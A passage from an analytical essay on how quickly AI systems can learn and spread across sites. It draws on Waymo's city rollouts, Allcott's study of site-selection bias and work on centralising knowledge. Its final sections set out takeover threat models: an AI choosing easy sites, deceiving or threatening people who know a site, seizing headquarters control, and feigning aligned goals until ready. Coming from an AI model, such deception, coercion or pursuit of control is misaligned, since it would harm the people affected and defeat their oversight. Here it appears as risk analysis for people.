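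A cautious operator would start with a few sites and expand in three stages, which takes 225 days in the table instead of 75. If some faults appear only in winter, each stage has to include a winter, and the rollout takes about three years.

### Are the first sites typical?

Waymo can now add a city much faster than it developed its driver. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that in some cities the company goes from mapping the streets to selling rides within months. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software if necessary. It says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", though it gives no counts.

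This supports the reply to the optimist, but some of a city's peculiarities appear only after launch. Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September 2026. By November, one of its cars had driven into a farmers' market after treating a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, and Waymo cars had also driven into active paving work, including wet asphalt (Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*). Police had recorded four minor crashes involving Waymo there, none of which were Waymo's fault.

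A company also chooses which cities to enter first, so its early experience may be a poor guide to the rest. The best evidence of this problem comes from an energy-saving programme in which a company called Opower sent households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households across the United States.

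Allcott used detailed data on 508,295 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. One method predicted about 1.92% of electricity use and another about 1.67%. The actual saving was 1.26%, so the predictions were between a third and a half too high. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

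Correcting for differences between households didn't solve the problem. Homes with electric heating had saved more at the early sites, and the later sites had three times the share of such homes, so one correction method raised the predicted savings. But savings at the later sites were smaller than at the early ones. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site had no correlation with the results.

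This is partly because energy companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. Companies also often began with their heaviest users, who had more to save. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 companies and worked with the first ten that agreed, so most of this wasn't a deliberate attempt to make the programme look good.

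Half a million households are enough to learn a lot about the ten sites where they live, but ten is still a small sample of sites, and nobody chose them at random. Given how much the sites differed, ten randomly chosen ones would typically have missed the average of the rest by only about 0.15 percentage points. The actual errors were 0.41 and 0.66 points.

Results from early sites can be dangerously misleading. Allcott describes two large trials of an operation to clear a neck artery. The trials accepted only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates. They went well, and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals.

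The first factories to install an AI may be unusual in similar ways, with better records, newer machines and more willing staff. Suppose the first dye works to install it average an 84% yield and the rest average 80%. A copy that starts work at one of the rest with a prior of 84% will overestimate the yield there by about 2.9 points after ten batches, and still by 1 point after 75. The error is largest at the start, when a fast learner depends most on its prior.

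But Allcott's results also give some support to learning from other sites. Randomised trials elsewhere predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself, such as comparisons of energy use before and after the letters. A copy of an AI may therefore learn more about changing suppliers from a well-designed experiment at another plant than from years of logs at its own, where the supplier and the shift always change together.

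### Can a head office hold the knowledge?

Hayek argued that decisions should stay with people on the spot because nobody else could have their knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case because it can turn local knowledge into data that a company can copy and hold centrally, and because it lets a head office process far more of that data.

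They describe a café chain in which both the head office and the local managers put effort into improving the business. If only the manager can have the local knowledge, the chain does best when she owns her café, because she then has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If the head office can have the knowledge too, central ownership is sure to do better whenever

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

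N is the number of cafés, and K is how many of them the head office can keep track of. λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when the head office coordinates the cafés. α is the share of that effort's value that she could produce without the head office.

In a chain of 1,000 cafés where α is 0.2, coordination must make effort 2.4 times as valuable if the head office can keep track of only 500 cafés. If AI lets the head office keep track of all 1,000, 1.2 times is enough.

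Some companies centralised decisions like this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of customer traffic. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central rather than local managers came to decide what each shop stocked.

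Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give conditions under which local control still wins:

- Some knowledge resists being turned into data, such as what a person reads in a customer's face.
- Rare situations may have left too little data to learn from.
- A distant controller may be too slow, as with a rover on Mars or a trading system that reacts in milliseconds.
- No contract or plan covers everything, so somebody at the site needs the authority to deal with surprises.
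- Laws may require a licensed professional or restrict the pooling of data.
- People may simply want a human judge or pilot.

They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy but think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

The model covers who should control knowledge once AI can transfer it, but not the time needed to acquire it. A head office that knows everything about 999 cafés still has to learn about the thousandth. Central control may make that harder, because in the model, managers who don't own their cafés have less reason to invest in local knowledge. A technician who expects the AI to take over her job may also see little reason to tell it about the syrup.

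### Delays that have nothing to do with learning

Amodei expects AI to learn a codebase by reading it, yet he described companies' adoption of AI as "fast, but not infinitely fast". He told Patel that a developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, almost immediately, but that large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to set it up for perhaps 3,000 developers. Senior managers also need to understand why it's worth the money and then explain that to the people below them.

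Patel replied that people often blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the model can't do the job. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. Hiring people is also risky, whereas a company can take on many copies of a model it has already vetted. Yet companies hire people all the time, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year in total.

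Patel is probably right that a model which could fully replace a good employee would overcome a lot of reluctance. Amodei said that many companies were already taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code. But companies have hired people for centuries and know roughly what can go wrong. A bad model can also make the same mistake at every site, not just at one as a bad new employee would, so it makes sense to check the model more carefully.

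Many of these delays occur once per organisation, not once per site. A chain with 1,000 cafés may need only one legal review and one security check, whereas the owners of 1,000 independent cafés would each have to decide separately. When a company buys from the same AI developer a second time, much of the work is already done.

Checking can be quicker across many sites too. The small hospital with one case of sepsis a week needed seven years to check its model, but a thousand such hospitals would together see enough cases in under three days. But pooling the cases shows how well the model does on average, so a hospital where it fails badly could go unnoticed.

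Political permission is harder to speed up. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo was operating in ten US cities but not in New York, where the mayor, the taxi lobby and trade unions opposed it. By October it was in 15 cities, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026), but Minneapolis was considering a rule that would require a paid human monitor in every driverless car. A bill in Washington would limit each company to 200 cars and postpone commercial service until 2028. In Denver, by contrast, state law gave the city almost no say, and Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe.

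Better learning won't remove this kind of legal barrier, although a good safety record might help. The barrier supports Narayanan and Kapoor's broader forecast but not the five-step argument, because a single vote can change a law that keeps an AI out, and other places may never pass one.

### Making sites alike

A company can also change its sites so that an AI has less to learn. If the owner of the dye works fits the same reactors everywhere, buys from one supplier and treats the water, average yields might differ by 1 point between works instead of 2. The formula then requires no local batches. A restaurant chain could mount every robot's camera at the same height, so the robots never have to adjust to a new view.

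This helps most where one owner controls many sites and would have replaced the equipment soon anyway. Rebuilding an old plant just to shorten an AI's learning by 75 days would rarely be worthwhile. Identical sites also share weaknesses, so if their seals crack in the cold, a cold spell could cause failures at all of them in the same week.

The people at a site are much harder to standardise. Opower's letters had the same basic design everywhere, yet the average saving ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across sites. Identical cafés would still have different customers, and their staff would develop their own ways of working.

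### Which sites would a harmful plan need?

Finally, the optimist argues that slow spread gives people time to notice problems and respond. Waymo's freeway ban is a good example. California acted six days after the cars entered the construction zone, and the company reported no injuries or collisions. If AI systems make similar mistakes in factories and hospitals, regulators may have many chances to step in before anything much worse happens.

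But a harmful plan depends less on the average site than on the sites it uses. Suppose half of 1,000 sites take more than 75 days to learn, but 20 of them take only a day. A plan that works from any ten sites can go ahead after a day, while one that needs all 1,000 has to wait for the slowest. Amodei gave Patel the example of polio eradication, which also has to reach every site. A vaccine has existed for decades, but health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote parts of Africa.

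People who worry about AI can accept that most sites are slow to learn, because an AI with harmful goals, or a person using one, could choose the easy ones. Much software is the same everywhere, and an attacker can practise unnoticed on a private copy. A thief who wants money from any one of a hundred companies can ignore the 99 with the strangest systems. Amodei thinks AI could seriously affect safety and national security even without learning on the job.

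An AI may not have to learn a difficult site at all if it can pay, deceive or threaten somebody who already knows it. Central control makes this easier, because whoever takes over the system at headquarters controls a thousand shops at once. Lobbying and control over the information people see don't require knowledge of a factory floor either, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can become political power through these means.

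Any protection from slow learning may also be temporary, because owners will want their AI systems to learn each plant and will help them do it. If that takes ten years, it provides at most ten years of protection. An AI that was only pretending to share its owners' goals could do good work until it knew the plants as well as anyone, and then cause trouble.

The optimist's case is much stronger for plans for lasting economic or military dominance. An AI that wanted to do without people would need power stations, mines, chip factories, ports and repair crews, which all depend on one another. If it needed 20 particular sites, and each had an independent 90% chance of being ready within a year, the chance of all 20 being ready would be only 12%. It would also have to keep them running through rare breakdowns it had never seen. Until it could, the people who knew how to fix them would have a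 great deal of power over the AI, because they could refuse to help.

War adds further difficulties because an enemy hides its sites, changes them on purpose and doesn't allow trial runs. Even a very capable AI's plans for a campaign might depend on facts it could learn only by starting the campaign.

The reply is that an AI could often replace a slow site with a faster one, or keep the existing staff at work instead of learning their jobs. Conquerors have often left local officials in place for the same reason. But staff who stay can resist, make deliberate mistakes or warn others, so keeping them would depend on controlling many people for a long time.

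The time that slow sites provide is useful only if people learn the right lessons from it. Companies will probably install AI first where records are good and mistakes do little harm, and good performance there may be poor evidence of how the same AI would behave in a power station. Allcott's remedy would help here too if a regulator picked some of the trial sites at random, including ones whose owners would never have volunteered.
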